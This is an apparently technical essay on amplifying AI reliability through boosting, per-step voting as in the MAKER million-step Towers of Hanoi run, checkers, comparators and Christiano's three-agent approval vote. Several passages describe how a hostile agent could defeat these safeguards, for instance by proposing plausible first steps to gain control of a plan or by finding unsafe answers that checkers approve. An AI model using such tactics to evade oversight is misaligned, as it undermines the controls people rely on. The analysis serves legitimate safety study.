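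*Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting* (Kearns, 1988) shows with a small example that repeating the algorithm and taking a vote is not enough. The cases that the algorithm should accept come in four types, with frequencies of 51%, 24%, 24% and 1%. The algorithm stops as soon as its rule accepts more than half of them. At least 99% of runs end with a rule that rejects the rarest type, so a majority vote over many runs almost certainly rejects it too. The error rate on cases that should be accepted therefore stays at 1% or more, however many runs are added.

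Kearns suggested training later runs on cases that earlier ones got wrong. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, found a version of this idea that works and proved it. His method trains three hypotheses:

1. The first learns from the original examples.
2. The second learns from a mixture in which the first is right on half the examples and wrong on the other half, so that copying the first would be no better than guessing.
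3. The third learns only from examples on which the first two disagree.

The final rule takes a majority vote of the three. If each has an error rate of at most α on its own set of examples, the final rule has an error rate of at most 3α² − 2α³ on the original examples.

To see where this comes from, suppose that each error rate is exactly α. Let b be the share of the second mixture on which the first two hypotheses are both wrong. Converting back to the original frequencies, they are both wrong on 2αb of all cases and disagree on 3α − 2α² − 2b. The vote is wrong whenever both are wrong, and on a fraction α of their disagreements. The total is

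2αb + α(3α − 2α² − 2b) = 3α² − 2α³.

The overlap b cancels out. If the first two hypotheses share more mistakes, they disagree less often, which leaves fewer cases for the third to get wrong.

Schapire applied the method recursively, as in a tree of votes, to make the error as small as desired. Freund (1990), in *Boosting a Weak Learning Algorithm by Majority*, instead combined the hypotheses in a single large vote and proved that his algorithm uses the smallest possible number of them.

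Boosting can correct mistakes that every ordinary run would repeat, but it has two demanding requirements. The first is labelled examples, because building the second mixture requires knowing where the first hypothesis is wrong. Two copies of an AI agent may visibly disagree on a new question, but training a third still requires the right answer.

The learner must also beat guessing on every possible mixture of examples. Kearns described a problem in which 1% of cases are trivial and the rest, under a standard cryptographic assumption, are too hard for any fast algorithm to predict. Solving the trivial cases and guessing the others gives 50.5% accuracy, but no fast algorithm can reach 51%. Retraining on the hard cases doesn't help, because the learner does no better than guessing on them.

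Even when both requirements hold, Schapire's guarantee bounds only the final rule's error rate on new cases drawn from the same distribution as the training examples. The rule may still fail every time on a few particular inputs, so a boosted policy can be extremely accurate without being benign.

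## Voting at every step of a long task

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, one wrong step ruins it, and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. Voting among three complete attempts doesn't help, because at least two of the three are right only 30% of the time. If three copies instead vote on each step before the next one begins, a step goes wrong 0.0298% of the time and the whole task succeeds 97% of the time. Both voting methods take 300 steps in total.

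Three attempts at a long task usually fail at different points. If the vote is on whole solutions, every attempt may contain a mistake by then. Voting on each step removes a mistake before later steps can build on it.

Von Neumann's first design also alternated steps with votes, but it grew exponentially with the length of the computation. A system of language models can avoid this growth if ordinary software counts the votes and stores the winner. Every copy then starts the next step from the same stored result, so the number of calls is the number of steps times the number of votes per step.

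### How the cost grows with the number of steps

Let s be the number of steps, and suppose that each vote continues until one answer is k votes ahead. By the formula for the lead rule, the right answer wins one vote with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). If errors on different steps are independent, all s votes come out right with probability

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s) ≈ exp(−s((1 − p)/p)^k).

To keep the chance of failure below a small δ, s((1 − p)/p)^k can be at most about δ. Solving for k gives

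k ≈ ln(s/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p)),

rounded up to a whole number. This is the first of the scaling laws that Meyerson and colleagues published in November 2025. The required lead grows only with ln s, so at p = 0.99 a task a thousand times as long needs a lead about 1.5 votes larger. Each vote takes about k/(2p − 1) calls, so the whole task takes about

sk/(2p − 1)

calls, which grows in proportion to s ln s. The calls in one vote can run at the same time, so with enough of them in parallel the running time grows only in proportion to s.

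Meyerson and colleagues tested their method on a puzzle with 1,048,575 steps. At p = 0.99, an agent without voting would finish it correctly about once in 10^4577 attempts. A lead of 2 would still leave 107 wrong steps on average. A lead of 3 would finish without error about 34% of the time and a lead of 4 about 99% of the time, because each extra vote of lead makes a wrong step 99 times rarer. The table shows what a 95% chance of success requires at other levels of accuracy.

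| Accuracy of one call | Lead needed | Average calls per step | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 | 3.2 million |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 | 4.3 million |
| 90% | 8 | 10 | 10.5 million |
| 60% | 42 | 210 | 220 million |

### How many steps to give each call

A builder could also ask each call for m steps at a time and vote on whole blocks, counting two replies as the same vote only if they agree on every step. A reply is entirely right with probability p^m. Meyerson and colleagues assume that the right reply competes with only one other, which contains one particular mistake and has probability (1 − p)p^(m−1). The right block is therefore p/(1 − p) times as likely as the wrong one, the same ratio as for single steps, so voting on blocks needs almost the same lead.

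The trouble is that most long replies match neither candidate. A reply matches one of the two with probability p^m + (1 − p)p^(m−1) = p^(m−1), so collecting one useful vote takes 1/p^(m−1) replies on average. If a reply's price is proportional to the number of steps in it, the cost of the whole task rises to about

sk / ((2p − 1)p^(m−1)),

which is exponential in m. The growth is slow until m gets close to 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.99, blocks of 10 steps make a useful vote about 9% more expensive per step, blocks of 100 make it 2.7 times as expensive, and blocks of 1,000 make it about 23,000 times as expensive.

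This calculation treats p as fixed, but a model's accuracy often falls as its input gets longer. Dividing the task avoids that problem but creates another, since one call may fail to pass on something the next one needs. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, measured both problems on a ledger-reconciliation task and predicted that dividing the work among agents that handle five steps each would start to help at about 10 steps. The divided system did better at all three lengths they tested (20, 50 and 100 steps), and its success rate was always within 9 percentage points of their prediction.

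A million-step task needs a much lower rate of bad handovers than a shorter one. If one handover in 10,000 loses something important, about 100 steps will start from bad information, and voting on those steps can't recover what was lost.

### The MAKER experiment

Meyerson and colleagues called their system MAKER, for maximal agentic decomposition, first-to-ahead-by-k error correction and red-flagging. They tested it on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

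Language models do badly at this puzzle when they have to write out the whole solution. Researchers at Apple found that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Thinking failed completely beyond about eight disks, according to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary by Cognizant, whose laboratory built MAKER. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports the same collapse on long lists of moves even when the prompt includes an explicit algorithm, and attributes it to small random errors that accumulate.

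In MAKER, each call makes one move. The prompt contains the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of all 20 disks. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, and that position becomes part of the prompt for the next step. Two replies count as the same vote only if the move and the position match exactly.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rates of several models on random samples of steps. They could do this easily because they already knew the right move and position at every step. The error rates stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, and some small models did about as well as more expensive reasoning models. They chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models. By their formula, a 95% chance of success required a lead of 3 votes, which is enough if a single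 call is wrong less than about 0.36% of the time.

They also tested whether errors tended to fall on the same steps. Two independent runs of gpt-4.1-mini on the same 10,000 sampled steps had no failing step in common. Independent errors would produce this result, but the sample was too small to rule out rare difficult steps. At the 95% confidence level, the full puzzle could still contain about 300 shared failures.

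The full run solved the puzzle with zero errors. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the theory predicts, so nearly all the cost came from the first three calls on each step. A weaker rule that accepts the first answer to reach three votes would also have solved the puzzle. One success can't establish a success rate, but a system without voting would have had almost no chance, because at an error rate of one in a thousand it would have made about a thousand mistakes.

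Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but in the wrong replies the model treated the first disk in one list as the top one, so it moved disk 13 instead of disk 2, the only correct move. The right answer's lead grew when extra samples were drawn afterwards, so it was probably the model's most likely answer. Requiring a lead of 3 votes still gives little protection on a step like this. If the right move has a 60% chance and a single wrong one has 40%, the vote picks the wrong move 23% of the time.

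Meyerson and colleagues suggest that dividing work this finely could also make AI systems safer, because each agent sees and does little and has less opportunity to collude with others. However, every vote in their experiment came from the same trained model, so if training had made that model hostile, every voter would have been a copy of a hostile model.

### Discarding suspect replies

MAKER discards any reply that is too long or badly formatted and generates another. This red-flagging is based on the idea that such replies often come from reasoning that has gone wrong. In one reply from the experiment, the model misread the position, found three legal moves where the strategy should have left only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit.

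In the full run, Meyerson and colleagues set the limit on reply length at 750 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with around 0.1% for shorter ones. But long replies were so rare that removing them barely changed the average error rate.

The bigger benefit of discarding suspect replies was that fewer errors fell on the same step. If every step were equally hard and errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two steps in the whole puzzle. They were both wrong much more often when the length limit was generous and a program repaired bad formatting instead of rejecting it. Discarding suspect replies removed some of these double failures. If a share v of replies passes the filter, the number of replies needed rises by a factor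 of 1/v, which is a small increase when v is close to 1.

The filtering code also rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, so it caught some wrong answers as well as badly formatted ones. It let through the wrong replies at step 10,241 because no disk was missing or repeated. Those replies put a larger disk on a smaller one, so a check of the puzzle's main rule would have caught them.

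### Steps that defeat the vote

The scaling laws assume that p is the same at every step. But a single step where the most likely answer is wrong is enough to ruin a task, however accurate the agent is on the other steps.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in a much shorter puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n coloured pieces on a line swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, each call made one move with the strategy supplied, and an answer needed a lead of 3 votes to win. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with n = 11, 16% with n = 12 and none with n = 13, which takes only 195 moves. Its error rate was near zero on most steps but above 50% on a few. In Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the same model's error rate was at most 8% on every step they measured.

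The typical mistake was in updating the board after a move, as when o4-mini left out one piece from a long row of identical red ones. Towers of Hanoi avoids this difficulty because every disk has its own number, and Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the pieces would help in their puzzle too.

Their voting baseline didn't include red-flagging, which they doubted would catch mistakes a model makes consistently. But a board with a missing piece is too short, so a check like MAKER's count of disks would reject it. The remaining votes might then favour the right answer. So their result is strong evidence against simple voting on every step, but weaker evidence against voting combined with a good filter.

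Pushkin and Abbé's own remedy gives the model more context when a step looks difficult. It first asks for several independent answers and, if they all agree, accepts that answer. If they don't, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it. The method discards sequences that contradict moves already made, then votes among the moves the rest propose for the current step. This can help because a model may get a step wrong when it comes first in a sequence but right when it comes second or third.

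This raised o4-mini's success rate at n = 13 from zero to 76%, using 4.7 times as many tokens as simple voting. At n = 17, it raised GPT-5.2's success rate from zero to 80% but used 21 times as many tokens as simple voting. Small panels often agreed on the same wrong move at this size, so Pushkin and Abbé had to sample 70 answers per step to expose the disagreement. The smallest possible steps are therefore not always best, even though they minimise cost in the scaling laws.

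### Checking instead of voting

A cleverer way of combining samples can't remove the factor of ln s in general. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, proved this for systems that can only draw samples at the current step, get no other sign of whether an answer is right, and can't return to earlier steps. Let γ be the gap in probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one. A plurality vote then needs a number of calls in proportion to s ln(s/δ)/γ², if there is a limit on how many different wrong answers can occur. Zhao and colleagues constructed tasks on which any such system needs at least

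(s / 4γ²) ln(s / 8δ)

calls on average. In these tasks, a wrong turn leads to situations that look exactly like the right ones, so nothing that happens later reveals the mistake. At p = 0.6, with γ = 0.2 and a 5% allowance for failure over 1,048,575 steps, the minimum is about 92 calls a step. The lead rule takes 210, so it could be at most about 2.3 times as expensive as the best method.

Checking answers can remove the logarithmic growth in calls per step. If a perfect checker examines each answer and the agent tries again until one passes, each step takes an average of (1 + c)/(1 − ε) calls, where c is the number of calls per check. At ε = 1% and c = 1, that is 2.02 calls per step for a task of any length, compared with 4.1 for voting on a million-step task.

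Checking less often can reduce the number of calls further. The agent checks its work at intervals and, when a check fails, goes back to the last point that passed. If a check takes the same number of calls however many steps it covers, the best interval is roughly √(c/ε) steps. In the same example, the agent would check every nine or ten steps and use about 1.2 calls per step in total.

Using an imperfect checker may take more calls than voting. Suppose the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, and that errors in repeated checks of the same answer are independent. Reaching 95% reliability over a million steps then takes six checks of every answer. Including retries, that comes to about 9.6 calls a step, more than twice as many as voting.

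Zhao and colleagues tested these ideas on GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model. On chains of 16 arithmetic steps with large numbers, it made a mistake on about 5% of steps and completed 51 of 100 chains without help. With a check after every four steps, 99 of 100 chains succeeded, using the equivalent of about 25 calls per chain. This was a favourable case because the check relied on a formula that ordinary software had worked out. Error rates also varied sharply within a chain, and a model that assumed a single error rate did not fit the data.

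They also linked problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, into chains of 16, where each answer feeds into the next problem. When GPT-6 Astra answered a whole chain in one call, it got every problem right in 64 of 70 chains. When it worked one problem at a time, with a check on each answer, it got all 70 chains right. The second method both divided the task and added checks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from dividing the task. The result also shows that a strong model may gain little from step-by-step work when the chain is short.

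### Carrying out a plan and making one

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution (following a plan) from insight (coming up with one). MAKER tests only execution. Its builders supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and the strategy left exactly one right move at every point. The position of the disks also provided nearly all the information needed for the next call. Cognizant describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan".

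In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, Meyerson and colleagues had agents, all running gpt-4.1-mini, divide the task themselves. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two easier ones and recombine the answers, some solved the smallest parts, and others voted on which proposals and solutions to use. As the number of votes required to win increased, the success rate rose to 100% for two five-digit numbers and about 95% for two six-digit numbers. This is a small step towards insight, because multiplication has a single right answer and well-known methods for breaking it into parts.

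Other tasks don't come with a sequence of correct moves. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) argues that an agent that always picks the step that looks best at the time can commit itself early to a bad course. Its overall result can then be arbitrarily far from the best one, even if it judges every step accurately by that short-term standard. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that planning one step at a time didn't consistently improve accuracy on well-defined tasks in which agents answer questions by calling data tools. Agents that planned everything at the start and revised only when necessary were about as accurate and used far fewer tokens.

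Voting on plans would also reintroduce a fallible judge, because exact matching fails when two replies express the same idea in different words. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could decide which replies mean the same thing. If matching errors picked the wrong winner once in 10,000 votes, they would cause about 100 wrong steps in a million-step task.

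## Choosing among many acceptable answers

Counting votes only works if good answers match. If a hundred agents each write a letter of apology to a customer, they may produce a hundred acceptable letters, no two alike. Counting can even favour a bad answer. Suppose that 95% of agents choose at random among 1,000 good answers and the other 5% all give the same bad one. Each good answer gets about 0.1% of the votes and the bad one gets 5%, so a plurality vote among many agents almost always picks the bad answer.

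Somebody therefore has to judge the answers instead of counting them. Christiano proposed that the agents do this themselves.

### Three agents and an approval vote

In Christiano's scheme, a builder draws three agents from the given distribution and lets them talk. Each agent then proposes an action. The agents hold an approval vote, in which each may approve as many of the three proposals as it likes. The proposal with the most approvals wins, with ties broken at random. The discussion lets agents explain their proposals and criticise the others, but it leaves them less time to think about their own. Christiano didn't know whether anything could make up for the lost time.

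The outcome depends on how many of the three agents are bad. The table uses an error rate of 1%.

| Bad agents | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.03% | Acceptable |
| One | 2.94% | Bad with probability q |
| Two or three | 0.03% | Bad, in the worst case |

Here q is the probability that a lone bad agent's proposal wins. The scheme fails with probability at most

3ε(1 − ε)²q + 3ε² − 2ε³,

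which is less than 3εq + 3ε². If the good agents can't tell a bad proposal from a good one, all three proposals have the same chance, so q is 1/3 and the error rate stays at about 1%. At q = 0.1 it falls to 0.32%. Only q = 0 gives the quadratic gain of a three-copy majority vote, with an error rate of 0.03%. Christiano called this the best case and thought a reduction by a constant factor more likely.

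The value of q depends on how the good agents vote. Suppose the bad agent approves only its own proposal, and both good agents approve both good proposals. If neither good agent approves the bad proposal, it loses by one approval to two. If one of them does, all three proposals tie, and the bad one wins a third of the time. If both do, it wins outright. When each good agent makes this mistake independently with probability a,

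q = 2a(1 − a)/3 + a² = (2a + a²)/3.

If good agents fall for bad proposals 10% of the time (a = 10%), q is 7%. The scheme stops helping when a reaches about 41%. Good agents must also recognise each other's proposals as acceptable. If each agent approves only its own, the vote is a three-way tie and q is back at 1/3.

### Whether the gain survives repetition

Christiano hoped that any real advantage in recognising good proposals would be enough, because builders could repeat the scheme in a tree, as they can with majority votes. If q stays at 0.1, three rounds reduce the error rate from 1% to 0.03%. But q may change, because the bad proposals that reach the second round have already won a vote.

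Suppose one in ten bad proposals fools everybody and the rest fool nobody. A lone bad proposal still wins 10% of the time in the first round, so the error rate falls to 0.32% as before. But in the second round, nearly all the remaining bad proposals are convincing, and each of three groups has a chance to produce one.

| Rounds | Agents | Error if each bad proposal wins 10% of the time | Error if one bad proposal in ten always wins |
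|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.32% | 0.32% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.10% | 0.90% |
| 3 | 27 | 0.03% | 2.7% |

The first round doesn't show which column applies. If agents approve bad proposals at random, repetition can even lower q, because a group can vote internally on whether to approve each proposal. With a majority vote of three, a 10% chance of approving a bad proposal falls to 2.8%, which lowers q from 7% to 1.9%. Internal votes don't help against any proposals that convince every agent.

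### Ninety-nine good answers and one bad one

Christiano gave an example in which no scheme can work. An agent picks at random among 100 answers, of which 99 are good and one is bad. If the copies of the agent with good answers cannot agree with each other at all, there may be no way to tell which answer is bad, because a million copies would produce about 10,000 votes for each answer. The error rate can then never fall below 1%, so Christiano thought reliability amplification impossible without some assumption about how good agents reach agreement.

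Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) proved a result with the same structure in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*. One of M possible actions is bad, and the proposer picks among all M with equal probability. A selector can draw any number of proposals but gets no other information about which action is bad. No such selector can do better than chance at preferring good actions to the bad one in every version of the problem.

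The proof compares a version in which action 1 is bad with one in which action 2 is bad. A useful selector must prefer action 2 to action 1 more than half the time in the first version, and the reverse in the second. But the proposals look the same in both versions, so the selector must behave the same way in each and can't meet both requirements. If each of the M actions is equally likely to be the bad one, any choice is wrong with probability 1/M, which gives Christiano's 1% when M is 100.

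When every answer is equally common, the selector needs another source of information, such as running a program, checking a proof or asking a reviewer who knows the subject.

### Amplifying a small preference

That information can be weak. A *comparator* is a judge that picks one of two answers. Its *edge*, σ, is the probability that it picks a good answer over a bad one, minus one half. A comparator that picks the good answer 60% of the time has an edge of 0.1. Repeating the comparison and taking the majority is an ordinary vote between two options with p = ½ + σ, so the majority of r independent comparisons is wrong with probability at most exp(−2rσ²).

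Sunkaraneni and colleagues built a selection procedure on this. It generates n candidates and shows each one to m *critics*, judges that accept or reject a single answer. Any candidate that a critic rejects drops out. The comparator then votes r times, an odd number, on every remaining pair, and the candidate that beats the most rivals wins. (This is Copeland's rule, from the theory of elections.)

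Write g for the probability that a proposal is good and c for the probability that a critic rejects a bad one, and suppose for now that critics never reject good ones. The procedure fails with probability at most

(1 − g)^n + n²(1 − c)^m exp(−2rσ²).

The first term is the chance that none of the n candidates is good. The second adds up, over pairs of one good and one bad candidate, the chance that the bad one gets past every critic and the good one then fails to beat it. If that never happens, every good candidate beats every bad one still in the contest. With U bad candidates left, each good one has at least U wins and each bad one at most U − 1, so a good candidate must come first. This holds however the good candidates fare against each other, so the agents never have to agree on a single best answer.

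The number of comparisons depends heavily on the edge. With eight candidates and no critics, keeping the second term below 1% takes 29 votes per pair at an edge of 0.4, but 439 at an edge of 0.1 and 2,739 at an edge of 0.04. Ten critics that each reject half of bad answers shrink the second term about a thousandfold, which can reduce the number of votes needed. But real critics sometimes reject good answers too. If each does so with probability γ, the bound grows by mγ, so ten critics with γ = 1% could add up to 10 percentage points to the failure rate.

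The bound requires that, once the candidates are fixed, repeated votes on the same pair are independent of each other, as are repeated criticisms of the same candidate. The comparator's random errors must also be independent of the critics'. Votes on different pairs may be correlated, because the proof only adds up probabilities. The first term also requires independent proposals.

The edge must also hold for every pair of a good and a bad answer. A good average isn't enough, just as it isn't for votes on a mix of easy and hard questions. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) cites earlier work on comparisons whose errors persist when the comparison is repeated, and warns that language-model judges share errors.

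Comparing every pair of eight candidates takes 28 matches, but a knockout tournament takes only seven. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) proves that the tournament's failure rate falls exponentially as the number of candidates and the number of votes per match both grow, if the model sometimes produces a correct answer and compares answers better than chance.

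Adding candidates without adding votes is much less effective. If a share w of the candidates in a round is wrong and a match has edge σ, the share in the next round is

w − 2σw(1 − w).

When the error rate w is small, each added round multiplies it by about 1 − 2σ and doubles the number of candidates needed. With an edge of σ = 0.1, cutting the error rate tenfold takes about ten more rounds, or over a thousand times as many candidates.

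For longer tasks, Sunkaraneni and colleagues apply the procedure at every step, and the chance that the whole task fails is at most the sum of the chances of failure at each step. But the selector must recognise a good intermediate step, which a checker for finished work may not be able to do. They show that judging a single step can be as hard as solving an entire problem, even when checking a complete solution is easy.

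### Checks that multiply the odds

A judge can also help without comparing answers. Consider a check that accepts a right answer with probability β and a wrong one with probability α. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an accepted answer is right:

odds after = odds before × β/α.

Aksu builds much of his theory on this formula. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 answers are right (p = 0.2), and that a check accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a ratio of 3. After one check, 180 right answers and 240 wrong ones remain. After four independent checks, about 131 right ones and 6.5 wrong ones remain. The odds that a remaining answer is right have risen from 1 to 4 to about 20 to 1, or a 95% chance. On a question with two options, a vote among many answers with p = 0.2 would almost always choose the wrong option.

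Checks have no threshold at one half, because the ratio only has to differ from 1. If it is below 1, the builder can treat rejections as acceptances. Checking can also take far fewer calls than voting. In Aksu's example, p starts at 0.55 and the ratio is 4. Five checks bring the error rate below one in a thousand with a few dozen calls, while his bound for a majority vote requires about 1,400 samples.

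The number of calls depends on more than the ratio, because the agent must generate a new answer after each rejection. In the first example, about one answer in seven passes all four checks, and finding one that passes takes about 20 calls if checking stops at the first rejection. Checks that accept 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones have the same ratio of 3 and give the same final reliability, but finding an answer that passes all four takes about 89 calls.

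Multiplying by the ratio for each check is valid only if the checks are independent given whether the answer is right. Running the same test suite twice on the same program usually adds nothing, because the second result repeats the first. Aksu proves that checks based on the same evidence, however many there are, can't together be more reliable than the best single decision based on it.

Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested a version in which several copies of a language model vote to accept or reject an answer. If too few approve, the generator tries again. In one task, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem, and a user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model gave a wrong reply in 62 of 100 trials. With six checkers, the failure rate was 15.6%, at about 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer.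 In the other task, GPT-3.5-turbo had to keep a password from a customer. It leaked the password in 11 of 50 trials without checks, and in 3.2% of accepted replies with them. (Watts and Sokol give the threshold as four approvals out of six, but their predicted failure rates fit their own formula only with a threshold of three.)

They also estimated in two ways how much extra work lower failure rates would take. The estimates differ because some bad answers are more convincing than others, as with the proposals above. The first treats all bad answers as equally likely to win approval. On the maths problem, it predicts that each further tenfold cut in failures adds about 3.8 times the work of producing an unchecked answer. The second gives each sampled answer its own approval rate, so the most convincing bad answers make up a growing share of the failures as the checks get stricter. This raises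 the predicted addition to 9.9 times. On the password task, the measured rate of 3.2% fell between the first estimate of 2.2% and the second of 4.2%.

Both estimates still predict that failures will fall exponentially. Watts and Sokol prove that this fall will continue if the answer checkers approve most often is safe, even if thousands of different answers are acceptable and bad answers are common. But nobody can examine every possible answer to confirm this condition, and an agent trying to do harm would look for an unsafe answer that checkers approve more often than any safe one.

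### Choosing among software patches

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, each with hidden tests that check whether a proposed fix (a patch) works. Two correct patches can look different, so counting identical ones helps little. Sunkaraneni and colleagues had GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, write eight patches for each problem. Critics first removed patches with too little support. A comparator then judged each remaining pair in both orders, and a patch won only if the comparator chose it both times.

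A single attempt solved 67.0% of the problems. At least one of the eight patches worked on 79.0%, the most any selector could achieve with that pool. The tested selector reached 76.4%, capturing 78% of the possible gain over a single attempt. Of the remaining failures, 89% were problems that none of the eight patches solved. Generating 16 patches instead of eight raised the maximum only to 79.2%.

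Extra votes soon stopped helping. Without critics, the comparator reached 75.5% with one vote per pair, 76.2% with three and 75.9% with fifteen. If the votes were independent and every pair had the same positive edge, fifteen votes should have done clearly better than three. The comparator is probably consistently wrong about some pairs, in which case more votes would never bring it to the 79.0% ceiling.

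The 76.4% also equals a published score for Claude Opus 4.5 in thinking mode, but that doesn't mean the two systems are equally capable. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that the software around a model can shift its score on this benchmark by up to 29.8 percentage points, and that the benchmark can't rank the top systems precisely. Comparing selectors on the same set of patches avoids differences caused by the surrounding software, although each solved task still adds 0.2 points to the score.

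The choice of selector can make a large difference. *SWE-World* (2026) separately tested three trained judges that chose among one coding agent's attempts. The agent solved 55.0% of the same benchmark with a single attempt. Choosing from eight attempts raised this to 68.2% with one judge, but only to 59.4% and 59.6% with the other two.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues also tested whether better information improves selection. They used a fixed set of patches from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, and varied only the information given to the comparator. With only the patches and the problem description, its average edge was 0.04. Access to the rest of the code raised the edge to 0.09 and the share of problems solved from 67.0% to 69.6%. They report that recovery rose from 24% to 40%, which implies a starting point of about 63%. But elsewhere they give an average of 66.4% for this model's patches, with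 the same ceiling. From that starting point, recovery would have risen from about 5% to 25%. The gain of 2.6 points is the same either way, and it is good evidence for their theory because the patches did not change.

### Where selection failed

The benefit varied widely across tasks and models. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two sets of maths problems (MATH and GSM-Plus), a set of programming problems (LiveCodeBench) and SWE-bench Verified. The simple rule takes a majority vote for maths, uses the public tests for LiveCodeBench, and picks the patch most similar to the others for SWE-bench.

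| Task and model | One attempt | Simple rule | Learned selector | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8 | 58.6 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| GSM-Plus, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.1 | 66.9 | 75.5 | 83.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 70.2 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 81.0 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8 | 57.4 | 67.1 | 76.6 |
| SWE-bench, Gemma-4-31B | 56.0 | 62.6 | 61.0 | 74.8 |

Selection beat majority voting by a wide margin on the maths problems, where the comparator's average edge was about 0.4. But the judge there was Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model than the ones that wrote the answers, so part of the gain may come from its own ability to solve the problems. Judging also took 98% of the tokens, so the selector used far more computation than the vote did.

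Comparisons worked better than accept-or-reject judgments on GSM-Plus. With eight candidates, two or more tied for the critics' top score on 93% of problems, so the scores often didn't determine which to choose. Choosing by the critics' scores alone solved 62.8% of problems, less than a majority vote.

The learned selector was no better than free public tests on LiveCodeBench. With Gemma's patches, it did slightly worse than simple rules such as choosing the shortest patch, which solved 62.8% of the problems. The same rule solved only 29.4% with patches from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where a random choice solved 53.8%, so a rule that works for one model can do much worse than random choice with another.

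On CommonGen, a task that requires writing a sentence that contains certain concepts, selection lowered the success rate from 80.5% to 73.0%. The comparator's preferences didn't match the requirement that every concept appear.

A dependable check can make learned judges unnecessary. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, the first plan worked on 59.5% of problems. Using a learned selector to choose among five plans per problem raised this to 99.0%, and so did using an ordinary program that checks whether a plan works. The learned selector used about 114 million tokens. Generating the same plans and checking them with the program used 18 million, and stopping at the first plan that passed would have used about 6 million.

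## Plans that span many decisions, and bad agents that are more capable

Christiano's three-agent vote chooses a single action. But a policy usually has to act many times, and an agent may choose each action to fit a plan it never states.

### When each step depends on an unstated plan

Suppose three engineers have to bridge a river and can agree on only one step at a time. The first has a suspension bridge in mind, the second an arch, and the third a row of beams on piers, but nobody writes a design down. They have to dig first, so the first engineer proposes anchor pits far back on each bank, the second proposes footings in the rock at the water's edge, and the third proposes foundations in the riverbed. All three proposals are sensible, so the vote is a tie, and the riverbed is picked at random.

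If they hold a fresh vote at each step and ties keep going to a random design, the first three steps will all follow the same design only one time in nine. The group will probably build something that matches none of their designs, even though nobody has made a mistake. The alternative is to follow the third engineer from now on. But the other two don't know where she wants the next pier, so they can't tell a good instruction from a bad one or take over if she falls ill.

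A hostile agent can exploit this by starting well. If its first proposal is as good as the others, it is chosen a third of the time and then controls everything that follows. Choosing one of three agents at random and following it to the end fails with probability ε, the same as using a single agent, and takes more work.

### A plan that any agent can continue

Christiano used the term "private state" for the plans and other working knowledge that an agent keeps to itself. His remedy requires the agents to be able to develop a *consensus private state*, a shared version that serves the same purpose as any private state one agent could produce. The engineers would have to agree on one design and record it, with their reasons, in enough detail for any of them to finish the bridge. If one engineer then fails, the others can carry on, and they can judge each later proposal against the shared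 design.

He also allowed a weaker version in which only two agents share a state, as long as the third can arbitrate if one of them later fails. The third engineer might not be able to design the next pier herself, but she must be able to tell which of the other two is right when they disagree about it.

The agents in MAKER, the system that solved the million-step puzzle, shared a consensus state from the start because every prompt contained the strategy and the current position. The reasoning behind a design is much harder to pass on. According to *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), teams tend to do well on work that splits into parallel parts, but communication overhead and coordination errors can make them do worse on sequential or tightly coupled tasks.

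*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested one ability that a consensus state requires, the ability to share and use private knowledge. It used *hidden-profile* tasks, in which each agent holds different clues and the group can find the answer only by pooling them. Reasoning models tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold clues that pointed to the right one. The weaker GPT-4o-mini shared enough evidence more often, but used it less well.

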